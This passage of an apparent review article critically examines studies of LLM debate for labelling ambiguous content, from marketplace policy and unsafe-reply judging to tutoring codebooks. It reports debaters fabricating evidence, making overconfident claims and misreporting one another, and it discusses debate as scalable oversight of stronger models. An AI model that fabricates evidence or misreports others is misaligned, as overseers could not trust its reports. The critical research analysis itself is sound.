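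Accuracy on Emotion nearly tripled, but the baseline is suspiciously low. GPT-4o scored 20%, while random guessing among six labels would score 17%. The model that proposes the two labels works much like that baseline, so its first choice should also have been right about 20% of the time. For the courtroom to reach 56% without examples, the model's second choice would have to be right at least 36% of the time, unless the judges often picked a label that neither side defended. It would be odd for the second choice to be right more often than the first, which suggests that the baseline was measured incorrectly.

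Jung and Jung count a text as ambiguous if GPT-4o's label changed at least once in five attempts. RTE has almost no ambiguous texts by this test, while ANLI and Emotion have more than 10% each. They report gains of up to 200% on the ambiguous texts in Emotion, relative to the same dubious baseline. The test finds texts that GPT-4o labels inconsistently, and these only partly overlap with texts on which people disagree. If a model labels the letter opener "violates" five times out of five, the listing counts as unambiguous even if the marketplace's reviewers disagree about it.

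### Letting the verdict be "unclear"

Every courtroom trial ends in one of the dataset's labels, even if both arguments are good. For some texts, a single label is the wrong kind of answer. Suppose a news report reads "The council put off its vote on the new bridge until May", and the summary reads "The council delayed the new bridge until May." One debater can honestly defend the summary as shorthand for delaying the vote, and the other can honestly attack it because it seems to say that construction was delayed. If the judge has to choose "faithful" or "unfaithful", the label won't show that the summary has two reasonable readings.

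*Beyond Single Models* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2025) describes Koupaee and colleagues' Madisse system, in which agents start with assigned stances on whether a summary is faithful and debate for several rounds. According to the paper, the debate can also identify ambiguity that comes from several correct interpretations. The opposing stances help even when neither side wins, because each debater has to work out the reading that supports its label.

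Davila and colleagues tried to detect ambiguity so that robots would ask before acting on a vague instruction such as "place a few yellow blocks on the red bowl". Their program wrote instructions for a simple scene with three blocks and one bowl in each of three colours, then replaced one precise term with a vague one. The vague term described a quantity ("a few"), a position ("near the yellow bowl") or an attribute ("crimson" for "red", "item" for "block").

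In their debate, no model is assigned a label. A leader either declares the instruction clear or proposes one question to ask the user. Two followers, each a different model, agree or disagree and give reasons, and the leader then revises its proposal. This continues until both followers agree or the debate reaches its round limit, with five given as an example. The same three models take part in every debate and take turns as leader.

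| Model | Ambiguity recognised alone | Ambiguity recognised when leading a debate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.0% | 48.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.3% | 40.0% |

Mistral improved greatly when it led the debate, most likely because Gemma, as a follower, kept spotting ambiguities that Mistral had missed. Most of the agreements in the debates Mistral led came in the second round, which is consistent with a leader accepting a correction. When Gemma led, it had to persuade two models that usually see no ambiguity. The best debate still did slightly worse than Gemma did without debate, and the debates took 22 to 28 seconds each on average, so an operator with these three models would do better to use Gemma alone.

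The percentages are consistent with a test of only 60 instructions, all designed to be ambiguous, so an agent that always asked a question would have scored 100%. Davila and colleagues also generated a clear version of each instruction but report no results on those versions, so readers can't tell how often the debates would lead to unnecessary questions. It is also doubtful that some of the test instructions are ambiguous. For example, "the crimson block" is unusual wording, but it fairly clearly means the red block in a scene where the only colours are red, yellow and green.

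Their figures on consensus are also inconsistent. According to one table, 82% of Gemma's debates reached consensus and 88% of those outcomes were right. That would make at least 72% of all its debates successful, but the figure reported elsewhere is 48.3%. The two sets of figures may come from different runs. The table's high accuracy figure for consensus outcomes is therefore poor evidence that agreed answers were correct.

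### Debaters who know something the judge doesn't

Older research on debate had a different purpose, which was to test whether a weak judge could supervise a stronger model by reading a debate between two copies of it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran the largest early test in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, with nine tasks and about five million model calls. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were four models ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

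In some tasks the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't read. They could quote from it, and a tool checked that the quotes were real. Every judge except Gemma 7B answered more accurately after a debate than without one. But all the judges did best when they could read the article themselves.

On other questions, such as mathematics and logic, the judge had the same material as the debaters. On these questions, debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, was less accurate than when it answered directly. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference.

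Most debates about policy resemble the unfavourable case. The judge is often the same model as the debaters, and its prompt already contains the whole policy and listing, so two more paragraphs about the letter opener give it no new facts.

A marketplace with thousands of past rulings could instead let each debater search them for support. The debater arguing "allowed" might find a decision about lamps made from shell casings, and the judge would then learn something from the debate. But if a search can find the relevant rulings without debaters, Kenton and colleagues' results suggest it is better to put the rulings straight into the judge's prompt, as Jung and Jung did with their precedents.

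### Persuasion against truth

The obvious objection to assigning sides is that a debater who is told to win gains nothing by admitting that the other side is right. A judge who is open to persuasion can also be argued out of a correct answer.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested this objection directly in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* The task was to decide whether an answer written by GPT-4 contained an error, which is close to a policy judgement because the judge compares a text with stated requirements. In some answers, GPT-4 had written a maths problem to a specification. In the others, it had checked claims against evidence or decided whether a question was answerable.

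Chen and colleagues compared single models and a simple vote with several forms of debate between two different models. In the competitive form, debaters defend opposite verdicts and try to convince a judge. In the consensus form, they revise their answers towards agreement, as in Du and colleagues' method. Chen and colleagues also designed a collaborative form, in which debaters still support their own positions before a judge, but their instructions are to supply missing evidence, concede correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. A program checks their quotations.

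The main score, F2, combines precision P (the share of flagged answers that really contain errors) with recall R (the share of real errors flagged), and gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

Competitive debate averaged 62 over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B as debaters and GPT-4o-mini as judge, while GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 81. Consensus debate scored 82 and collaborative debate 84. The competitive transcripts contained more fabricated evidence and more overconfident claims than the others. On a separate test of school mathematics with two smaller models, the accuracy of competitive debate fell from 88% to 47% when the budget rose from four calls to eight.

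The F2 scores make competitive debate look worse than it was, at least for this pair. Chen and colleagues also report F1, which weights precision and recall equally, and both quantities can be calculated from the two scores. Their main single run gives the following values.

| Task | Competitive: precision / recall | Collaborative: precision / recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maths problems | 67% / 64% | 64% / 100% |
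| Fact verification | 70% / 62% | 63% / 94% |
| Answerability | 73% / 37% | 65% / 90% |

The collaborative judge caught nearly every error but raised many false alarms, while the competitive judge missed far more errors but was somewhat more often right when it flagged one. F2 favours the collaborative judge's behaviour because it gives more weight to catching errors than to avoiding false alarms. If 60% of a set of answers contained errors, a checker that flagged every answer unread would get an F2 of 88. On the maths problems, 36% of the collaborative judge's flags were wrong, and a moderator with that rate would take down many posts that break no rule.

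That explanation doesn't account for competitive debate's poor results with other pairs of models. When GPT-4o-mini debated the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 about answerability, the judge caught about 11% of the errors, and only half of its flags were correct.

Chen and colleagues explain the failure with a result from game theory about cheap talk, meaning messages that have no direct consequences for the sender. Suppose both debaters would argue just as confidently whether or not their label was correct. Their arguments then carry no information, and a sensible judge ignores them, so neither debater has a reason to argue differently. This situation is stable, and the judge does exactly as well as it would without a debate. Competition alone therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement. A real judge can do worse, because it may not ignore the arguments.

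That much is convincing. The paper also proves that collaborative debate ranks above consensus debate, and consensus debate above competitive debate. This proof is less impressive because it compares the worst stable outcome for competitive debate with the best stable outcomes for the other two. It also defines collaborative debaters as agents that want to inform the judge, whereas in practice one can only prompt models to do so.

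The experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, and they suggest that the problem is the instruction to win. The collaborative debaters still held opposite positions but did much better. Sukova's advocate was useful for a similar reason, since its prompt asked it to explain the text in light of a label and didn't mention an opponent to beat. The collaborative form also had several other improvements, so the better results can't be attributed to the change of goal alone.

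Debate also needs two models that make different mistakes. Chen and colleagues calculated that a judge who always sided with whichever debater was right would remove between 18% and 77% of the better model's errors, depending on the pair and the task. The actual gains were far smaller. Over ten runs, collaborative debate beat the better single model by two to three points when the debaters were about equally good, but the gain shrank or disappeared when one was much weaker. Skipping the debate when the two models already agreed improved both collaborative and competitive debate, though competitive debate stayed behind. This rule is at odds with the original reason for assigning sides, which was to get an argument when nobody disagrees.

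Some evidence favours debate. Kenton and colleagues rated debaters by how often they won, and every model won more often when defending the correct answer. They also let one debater choose its answer and assigned the other answer to an opponent. When the first debater chose wrongly, judges noticed much more often than when a single adviser argued for the same wrong answer unopposed. When it chose correctly, the opponent made judges slightly less accurate. Adding an opponent therefore doesn't always improve accuracy overall. On the reading tasks, where the first debater was right 88% of the time, judges were more accurate with the unopposed adviser.

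Truth can give a debater an advantage only if the question has a true answer, and disputes about values may not have one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, staged debates on 145 questions without a correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They first recorded which side each model took by itself. Models won more often when they argued for that side, but when another model compared individual arguments, it often rated those that went against the writing model's own view as clearer and more relevant.

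Their judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also tended to give the same verdict on a question regardless of the debate. For each question, it judged 12 simultaneous debates, with different debaters and the sides swapped, each in both argument orders. On average, 84.5% of those 24 verdicts agreed. Carro and colleagues suspect that it mostly ruled by its own prior opinion. A marketplace that used such debates to decide whether the letter opener is "disrespectful to the victims of war" would get a fairly stable label, but might wrongly credit the arguments for a verdict that came from the judge's prior opinion.

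The order of the arguments can also sway judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports an experiment that showed judges the same debates in both orders. Gemma judges that began with mostly correct beliefs were right 77.0% of the time before the debate. Afterwards, they were right 94.8% of the time if the correct side's argument came first and 29.3% if it came second, so at least 65% of their verdicts must have depended on the order. Their average across both orders was 62%, so reading the debate made them less accurate overall. Judges that began with mistaken beliefs mostly improved, but for Llama and Gemma this looks more like a drift towards chance than learning.

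Speaking order also affects human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), they were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Carro and colleagues found a bias toward the second speaker in debates where that speaker could answer the first, so either fixed order can bias the verdict.

Kenton and colleagues found that running debates in both orders didn't change average accuracy, and concluded that randomising the order is enough. That works for measuring a system's accuracy but not for labelling a single listing, because whether the seller's letter opener stays up could then depend on which order was picked. Running the judge once in each order takes one more call and shows whether the verdict changes. If it does, a person should look at the listing. Even if the verdict stays the same, the judge may only be repeating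 its initial opinion, so the marketplace also needs to record the label the judge gives before it reads any arguments.

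## Debating panels that judge unsafe replies and harmful posts

Few of the debates described so far dealt with harmful content, although moderation is an obvious use for them. According to a survey of moderation research, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a prosecutor, a defender and a judge together improve "decision quality on ambiguous content". Four systems that judge unsafe replies or harmful posts allow a check on that claim. In all four, the best debate scored higher than a single run of the same models, but other things can raise a score too. Three questions help to sort them out:

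- Did the baseline get as many model calls? A debate may use a dozen calls on one post, and a dozen calls without any debate might also beat one.
- Who made the reference labels, and how well did those people agree? If experts match one another with a kappa of 0.7, a system that reaches 0.7 is already doing about as well as another expert would.
- Did the researchers score the ambiguous cases separately?

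### A critic and a defender who may agree

HAJailBench is the largest of these tests. It contains 11,100 replies by language models to harmful requests, many of which were worded to get past the models' safeguards. A judge has to decide whether each reply is unsafe. For *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Dachuan Lin, Guobin Shen and colleagues built both the collection and the debating judge they tested on it.

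The annotators were apparently the researchers themselves, since the paper mentions an "internal author-annotation workflow". They scored each reply from 1 (harmless) to 10 (direct, detailed help with something harmful), ignoring how bad the request was. One person scored the reply first, and GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model scored it too. If any two of these scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored it without seeing the models' scores.

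To combine the human scores, Lin and colleagues sorted them into safe (1–4), suspicious (5–6) and unsafe (7–10) bands. The final score was the average of the scores in the most common band, so scores of 4, 7 and 8 became 7.5. If three people's scores fell in three different bands, the reply got a 5 or a 6.

This saves a lot of work, but it biases the labels towards GPT-4o. Somebody rechecked the first person's mistakes when GPT-4o clearly disagreed, but not when both models made the same mistake. Lin and colleagues also use GPT-4o as the strong judge they compare their debate with, so GPT-4o's score is probably a little too high. They give no figure for how well the annotators agreed with one another, so it is hard to say whether a kappa of 0.73 is mediocre or about what a second person would achieve.

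The debating judge runs on one small model. The program first filters out refusals, removes text that the reply copied from the request, and picks the five safety aspects that seem most relevant. A critic then looks for violations in those areas and proposes a risk level. A defender offers innocent readings and missing context, and proposes its own level. Unlike the debaters in Courtroom-LLM, the two can agree. They debate for up to three rounds, stopping early if they reach the same level or start repeating themselves. A judge then reads the exchange and gives the final score.

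| Judge | Kappa with human labels | Cost per 10,000 replies |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, no debate | 0.759 | $9.03 |
| Qwen3-14B, no preparation or debate | 0.520 | $0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B, preparation only | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| Qwen3-14B, one round | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, two rounds | 0.714 | $3.60 |
| Qwen3-14B, three rounds | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| Qwen3-14B, four rounds | 0.726 | $4.36 |
| Qwen3-14B, five rounds | 0.722 | $4.66 |
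| JailJudge with Qwen3-14B | 0.555 | $4.30 |

Kappa is already close to its peak after the first round of debate. Two more rounds add about 0.04 in total, and after that kappa falls slightly. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to noise from over-long debates, but it is only about 0.01 and they give no error bars. The choice of five aspects matters little, since kappa is still 0.724 without it.

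Three rounds of debate with the small model perform close to GPT-4o for 46% of the price. Judging the whole benchmark costs about $10 with GPT-4o and a bit under $5 with the debate, so the saving is tiny at research scale. It would matter to a platform that judges 100 million replies, which would pay about $90,000 with GPT-4o and $41,000 with the debate. The prices date from summer 2025 and the GPT-4o version from November 2024, so an operator can't infer from these figures what a current strong judge would score or cost.

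JailJudge looks like the right comparison for debate at an equal number of model calls. This earlier system also calls the model several times, collects several judgements and includes a vote, and it costs about the same as three rounds of debate. Debate scores 0.18 higher than JailJudge. But JailJudge scores slightly below Lin and colleagues' own judge without debate, which costs less than a third as much, so beating JailJudge doesn't show that debate is a good use of the money. Running the no-debate judge three times and taking a vote would cost less than three rounds of debate, but Lin and colleagues didn't report that test.

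Still, a gain of 0.16 is large. Repeated runs of one judge tend to repeat its errors, so a vote alone probably wouldn't produce it. A single judge told to write out the case for and against before scoring might do better, and that would be a useful test too.

The researchers could also have reported separate results for hard cases, but they report only totals. The benchmark stores the ten-point scores, so anyone could pick out the replies in the suspicious band, and the researchers know which replies went to a second review. Worse, kappa here uses a two-way label, so every reply in the suspicious band counts as either a success or a failure of the safeguards, even though annotators were told to put borderline replies there.

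### Confidence for each label

A post can break several rules at once. For example, a parent might write that her son Leo, aged six, has started new medication and that a social worker visited on Tuesday. Mao, Hills and colleagues (2025) designed a debate for such posts in *Automated Data Enrichment using Confidence-Aware Fine-Grained Debate among Open-Source LLMs*. They used 1,901 Facebook posts, labelled with the kinds of information about children each exposes, and 350 Reddit posts from a mental health collection, labelled with life events such as a bereavement or a lost job.

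Each agent goes through the labels one at a time, giving a reason and a yes or no for each. If all agents choose the same labels, the system records them. Otherwise, each agent reads the others' reasons alongside its own and, for every label, restates its view, criticises the other view, and then keeps or changes its answer. If the agents still disagree after this single round, the system takes a vote, breaking ties at random, or asks a larger model to judge.

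Each agent sends the other a confidence score for each label. In Leo's case, an agent might give "health" a 9 out of 10 and "disruptive home life" a 4, a difference that a single score for the whole answer would hide. Mao and colleagues tried two ways to get these scores. In the first, the agent states them. In the second, the program asks the same model the same question five more times. If "health" appears in four of the five extra answers, its confidence is 0.8, which the program rescales to a number between 1 and 10. A separate small model also compares the agent's reasons, sentence by sentence, with those in the extra answers and scores how much of the reasoning recurs. On posts where agents disagreed, confidence from repeated answers tracked accuracy better than stated confidence did, although all the methods tracked it less well on the Facebook posts.

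The scores below are macro-F1, the average of each label's F1 score, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Method | Life events | Children's information |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen, one answer | 0.737 | 0.808 |
| Qwen, five answers combined | 0.735 | 0.814 |
| Three Qwen agents, ordinary debate | 0.717 | 0.811 |
| Three Qwen agents, confidence per label | 0.735 | 0.810 |
| Qwen and Mistral, ordinary debate | 0.716 | 0.804 |
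| Qwen and Mistral, confidence per label | 0.740 | 0.814 |

These numbers are all nearly the same. The best debate beats a single answer from one model by 0.003 and 0.006, while repeated runs of the same method typically vary by about 0.01. Mao and colleagues also say that debates "do not consistently outperform self-consistency", the method in the second row.

The debate also used more model calls, with 14 for each contested post compared with five for the method that performed equally well. Each of the two models answers once, answers five more times to measure its confidence, and answers again after reading the other's response.

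The two-model debate scored 0.739 on life events and 0.805 on the Facebook posts without confidence numbers, so those numbers added little. Without the instruction to work through every label, it scored 0.715 and 0.785, worse than one model answering alone. An agent that reads another's answer without having to argue each point seems to give up some of its correct labels.

Three PhD students labelled the life events, with advice from a domain expert. Before discussion, their mean kappa, calculated with a version for more than two labellers, was 0.71 on the eight broad categories. Three domain experts labelled the Facebook posts, but Mao and colleagues give no agreement figure for them. Both groups then discussed their disagreements and voted on any they couldn't settle. The reference labels therefore also came from debate, and the scores measure how often the models' debate reaches the same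 label as the people's.

The agents disagreed about 26% of the Reddit posts and 29% of the Facebook posts. They debated only these posts, so the small differences in the table come from them. Mao and colleagues don't give separate scores for the debated posts, and such scores would only partly cover the posts that people disagree about.

In a further test, the debate's arguments were more useful than its labels. A larger model rated how much risk each Facebook post posed to the child. Its macro-F1 was 0.561 with the post alone, 0.571 with the debate's labels added, and 0.662 with the full text of the debate. Adding the experts' labels instead also gave 0.571. Reasons from five separate answers raised the score to 0.640, so most of the gain from the debate text came from having reasons to read, and the exchange between agents added a little more.

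### Past cases and pictures

Some posts are harmful only because of how the picture and the words combine, while others look harmful but aren't, as when somebody asks about the history of a bomb and attaches a photograph of one. *Aetheria* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) turns every picture into a written description and holds the debate in text. One agent retrieves similar past cases from a library of 3,000 and notes how they differ from the new one. A strict debater then reads the post in the worst plausible way, a loose debater looks for a harmless purpose, and an arbiter rules after two rounds.

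The arbiter applies three rules in order. If the loose debater has shown a harmless context, the post is safe. Otherwise, if the strict debater has found a concrete violation, the post is unsafe. If neither side has a clear case, the post is safe. The last rule is a sensible way to avoid taking down too many posts, but it means that "safe" covers both posts that are plainly fine and posts on which neither side had a clear case.

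He and colleagues report F1 for posts with text, with a picture, and with both. Removing parts of the system had these effects:

| Version | Text | Picture | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full system | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| No retrieval | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| No loose debater | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| No strict debater | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Arbiter alone | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The fall to 0.70 may overstate how much debate helps, because the arbiter alone did suspiciously badly. Its precision and recall imply that it labelled about 73% of all the cases correctly. To build the test set, He and colleagues started with the labels of two existing collections and ran eight models on the cases. All eight models agreed with the existing label on about 74% of them. GPT-4o, the arbiter, should get nearly all of those easy cases right and a fair number of the others. It may have been instructed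 to weigh arguments that were no longer there. It also had only one model call per case, while the full system makes six.

On posts with both text and a picture, the arbiter does nearly as well with one debater as with two, so the benefit there comes from having an analysis to read and hardly at all from the opposition. On pictures alone, the second debater seems to help. A second round of debate raised F1 only from 0.8501 to 0.8502. Retrieval helped more on the mixed posts, where removing it lowered recall from 0.85 to 0.75. This fits the earlier finding that judges benefit from arguments mainly when the arguments contain new information.

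Three people, two of them senior experts, voted on the 26% of cases where the models had disagreed with the existing label or with each other. Their agreement was 83%, according to He and colleagues, who don't name the measure. This figure is more informative than most because it covers only the hard cases. However, He and colleagues then report every result by type of post and none separately for the hard cases, although they had already marked them.

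*MV-Debate* (Lu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) lets its agents look at the picture directly. One examines only what is explicit, another looks for hidden meaning, a third checks whether the picture contradicts the words, and a fourth considers the social context. After each round, a judge scores their answers, a critic suggests improvements, and the best-scoring agents try again. Only the best answer carries over to the next round, where all the agents read it.

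On 500 sarcastic and sincere posts, three open-weight models that had scored between 69% and 75% alone scored between 80% and 82% in this debate. But the judge in those runs was Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 82.5% alone, and two OpenAI models did the criticising and the final summing-up. The weaker models seem to have written suggestions, and the stronger ones to have chosen among them.

The run in which Claude played the four debaters as well as the judge is better evidence, because the judge was no stronger than the debaters. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 90.2% on sarcasm and from 72.2% to 80.4% on hateful memes. On celebrity misinformation it rose by less than two points, and F1 fell from 73.9 to 69.2. A debate that runs all three rounds takes roughly 28 model calls, whereas the single model was called once. When Lu and colleagues removed the critic and its suggestions, about two thirds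 of the gain on sarcasm disappeared. Much of the benefit may therefore come from revising an answer after criticism, which doesn't need four debaters.

In another test, every agent could read all the previous answers, as in ordinary debate. Claude's accuracy on sarcasm dropped to 80.4% and that of Llama 4 Maverick, one of the open-weight models, to 70.1%. Both models scored higher with no debate.

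Lu and colleagues took their labels from three existing collections and don't say who assigned them or how well the annotators agreed. They also don't separate ambiguous posts from clear ones. For the sarcasm collection, they cite a paper about detecting stress from physiological signals, presumably because the two datasets share an abbreviation.

### How the average can rise without the ambiguous cases

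None of the four supports the survey's statement about ambiguous content, because none of them measured it. A better average doesn't show whether the statement is true. Suppose the marketplace tests a single judge and a debate on 1,000 listings, and its own reviewers disagree about 200 of them. The cells give the number of correct labels.

| | 800 clear listings | 200 ambiguous listings | All 1,000 |
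|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single judge | 720 (90%) | 110 (55%) | 830 (83%) |
| Debate | 776 (97%) | 104 (52%) | 880 (88%) |

Debate is five percentage points more accurate than the single judge, but the whole gain comes from clear listings, where one agent points out a blade that another missed. On ambiguous listings, such as bayonet letter openers, debate is slightly less accurate than the single judge and barely better than chance, so it would not help a marketplace that bought the system to settle those cases.

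Researchers need the individual human labels to make this split with real data, but most collections keep only the final one. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, used a hate-speech collection that keeps them. They measured the spread of the human ratings for each post and counted the quarter with the widest spread as contested. Five copies of a model, each given a different concern such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, then judged 1,000 posts without debate.

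The copies split three to two on 762 of the posts, so sending every split to a person would save little work. Wawer and Chudziak were better able to identify the posts people disagreed on by comparing the copies' reasons as well as their votes. People disagreed most on posts where the copies gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. Given a random contested post and a random uncontested one, the combined measure ranks the contested post higher 72% of the time, compared with 66% for the vote split alone.

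Agreement among the agents was a weaker sign of human agreement when their reasons were similar. When at least four agents agreed, human disagreement averaged 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1 if their reasons were similar and 0.34 if they were different. Only 41 posts were in the similar-reasons group, so the difference may not hold up. If it does, it is a problem for debate, because agents that read one another's reasons will probably end up with similar ones.

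Outside moderation, Lee and Kim (2026) scored debate on uncertain cases alone, which are the right cases to test it on. In *TRAE*, they had three models label sentences from a Korean collection as environmental, social, governance or irrelevant, and sent a sentence to debate only if the models disagreed or weren't confident enough. On those sentences, debate matched expert labels more often than a majority vote did, at every confidence threshold they tried. However, the judge in the debate was a stronger model than the three voters and had extra time to reason, so some or all of the advantage may come from the judge.

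A stronger judge can greatly improve decisions on uncertain cases without any debate. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) includes a test on 200 replies that two people labelled for safety. The main automatic judge was unsure about some of these and would hand them over to a second judge. Among these uncertain cases, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the nine harmful replies and wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless ones, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless ones.

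The main judge passed ten other harmful replies with high confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and missed the other nine. A debate that starts only when models disagree or have low confidence would probably never have started on those nine. They may be real violations that all these models miss in the same way. But the two people who labelled the replies disagreed about 29 of the 200, and one of them had the final say, so the other might also have passed some of the ten.

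## Model coders who discuss a written codebook

Social scientists had to label ambiguous texts long before online platforms did. They call this work qualitative coding, which is unrelated to programming. A written codebook defines categories, or codes, and coders decide which apply to each text. In a study of tutoring, for example, the code "encouragement" might cover praise for a student's effort or for a correct answer.

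*SCALE* (2025) describes a routine in which two or more researchers label the same 10 to 20 texts separately, then meet to discuss the ones they labelled differently and make the codebook more specific. They usually use kappa to decide whether they agree well enough to stop. After three to five rounds, they apply the finished codebook to the rest of the collection. A marketplace could train its reviewers on a weapons policy in the same way, for example by having them discuss whether the policy covers letter openers.

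Such a meeting produces a label for each disputed text, and may also produce a better rule, which affects every other text. None of the debates described so far changed the policy the agents were applying, but some experiments with model coders did.

### Settling one remark at a time

In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025) kept the codebook fixed and tested whether discussion improves the labels. They used 579 utterances from three hour-long online tutoring sessions in ninth-grade algebra. Trained people had already coded each utterance twice and resolved their differences. The codebook has eight codes, including greeting, instruction, guiding feedback and time management. An utterance can have several codes or none, so coding each utterance requires eight yes-or-no decisions.

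Two copies of a model code each utterance separately. If their codes differ, they criticise each other's choices and answer again. If they still differ, a third copy reads both answers and decides. For comparison, one copy also codes every utterance alone.

Borchers and colleagues ran this with six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each of the two coders had a bold, empathetic or balanced persona, which gives six possible pairings. The team also tried three levels of temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. They report just over 77,000 coding decisions. That total is probably per model, since 579 utterances, eight codes and 18 combinations of pairing and temperature make about 83,000 decisions for each model.

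The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the human ones, averaged over all the settings.

| Model | After discussion | Single agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 90.0 | 89.9 |
| Phi-3 14B | 89.5 | 89.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 89.3 | 89.7 |
| WizardLM 2 7B | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| OpenHermes 7B | 84.9 | 85.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.6 | 85.5 |

Discussion scored higher than the single agent for one model in six, by a tenth of a point, which is within the margin of error. Borchers and colleagues also compared the two methods for each combination of model, code, persona group and temperature. Of these 432 comparisons, 70 showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests, and 65 of those favoured the single agent. The five that favoured discussion all came from OpenHermes on one code, guiding feedback.

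Higher temperatures made the two coders less likely to agree immediately in all six models, and giving them different personas did the same in four. But the personas had no detectable effect on accuracy, and higher temperatures lowered it slightly in two models. Llama's coders failed to agree in 21.7% of cases and DeepSeek's in fewer than 0.1%.

That result doesn't rule out a benefit from BARRED's strict and lenient judges, whose personas specify how to read a borderline case. The "bold" and "empathetic" personas describe how an agent argues, but not whether it should read "encouragement" broadly or narrowly.

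The percentages in the table also make the models look better than they were, because the right answer to most of the eight questions is no. Borchers and colleagues' published frequencies show that people applied the average code to about 7.6% of utterances. A coder that never applied any code would match them on about 92% of decisions, more than any model did. The 92% is approximate because the frequencies don't correspond to whole numbers out of 579, so they may describe only part of the data. The models did find some of the codes that people had applied, which such a coder never would, but they must also have applied many that people had not. The percentage of matching decisions can't show whether discussion changed the balance between the two.

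Borchers and colleagues then read 150 conversations from the one successful combination, all of which ended with the agents correctly adding or removing "guiding feedback". The agents were told to justify their codes but gave a reason in only about 80 of 900 turns, and they sometimes misreported each other's choices. Because reasons were rare even in these conversations, it is hard to credit the result to argument, and asking the same model for a second answer might have worked as well.

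The agents also couldn't settle some of the disputes because they saw only one utterance at a time, a lack of context like that in the photograph of a blade with no scale. "We found them" could be praise, feedback on a step or neither, depending on what the student had just done. One agent invented the context, writing that the tutor was asking whether the student remembered what a factor is.

Borchers and colleagues suggest that discussion could add little because the codebook was already mature. That may be part of the explanation, but people still disagreed when they used it. *Disagreement as Data* (Tajik, Simon and colleagues, 2026) reports human kappas for the same codebook ranging from 0.85 for greetings to 0.60 for questions that check a student's understanding. Those questions were also the most common code, at 26% of utterances, so there was plenty of ambiguity left to discuss.

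*SCALE* reports the opposite result. Its two coders, both copies of GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, discussed their conflicts for up to three rounds, and removing the discussion lowered average accuracy by 14.3%. These models are stronger than most of the six that Borchers and colleagues used, which could explain the difference. But the datasets contained only 40 to 200 texts, and in the smallest, a single text changes accuracy by 2.5 points. Repeating each test ten times averages out the models' randomness, but not the effect of which 40 texts happened to be in the set. On tasks where a text can have several codes, *SCALE* also counts every code that the coders correctly left off, which inflates its accuracy in the same way.

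### Recoding with the coders' own rules

In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) let the discussion change the instructions. They used four collections: explanatory dialogues, cases from the European Court of Human Rights, interview answers about music, and abstracts of medical papers. They took five codes from each collection, with 500 texts per code.

Two copies of GPT-4o-mini took one code at a time and labelled it present, absent or undecidable. They discussed their conflicts for up to three rounds. Whenever they resolved one, they wrote a rule for similar cases. Both then coded the whole collection again, with the discussions and new rules in their prompts.

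In the marketplace, the two agents might settle their argument about the letter opener by agreeing on the rule "judge a converted weapon by its present use". Both would then relabel every listing by that rule. Depending on whether the rule is good, this could correct or introduce dozens of errors in listings that they had never discussed.

The two coders agreed very well, with a kappa above 0.85 on every code. Their match with the human labels was much worse. Kim and Mitchell measured it with F1, which gives equal weight to precision P and recall R:

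F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 averaged 0.68 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. Judges can have such a score despite such high agreement if they make mostly the same mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 100 listings violate the policy. One judge flags 25 listings, and 15 of those are real violations. Its precision is 15/25 = 0.60, its recall is 15/20 = 0.75, and its F1 is 0.67. A second judge flags the same 15 violations, eight of the same harmless listings, and two other harmless ones. Its F1 is also 0.67, and the two judges give the same label to 96 listings, with a kappa of 0.89.

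F1 gives no credit for the harmless listings that a judge leaves alone, so it is a stricter measure than the percentage of correct decisions used in the tutoring experiment. If 10% of DeepSeek's tutoring decisions were wrong and people applied codes in 7.6% of all decisions, its overall F1 was at most about 0.60. Its 90% is therefore not evidence of better coding than the F1 of 0.68 in the listings experiment.

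But 0.68 may be poor too. Kim and Mitchell removed some texts before scoring so that the more common answer wouldn't dominate. If this left equal numbers of texts with and without the code, a coder that answered "present" every time would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

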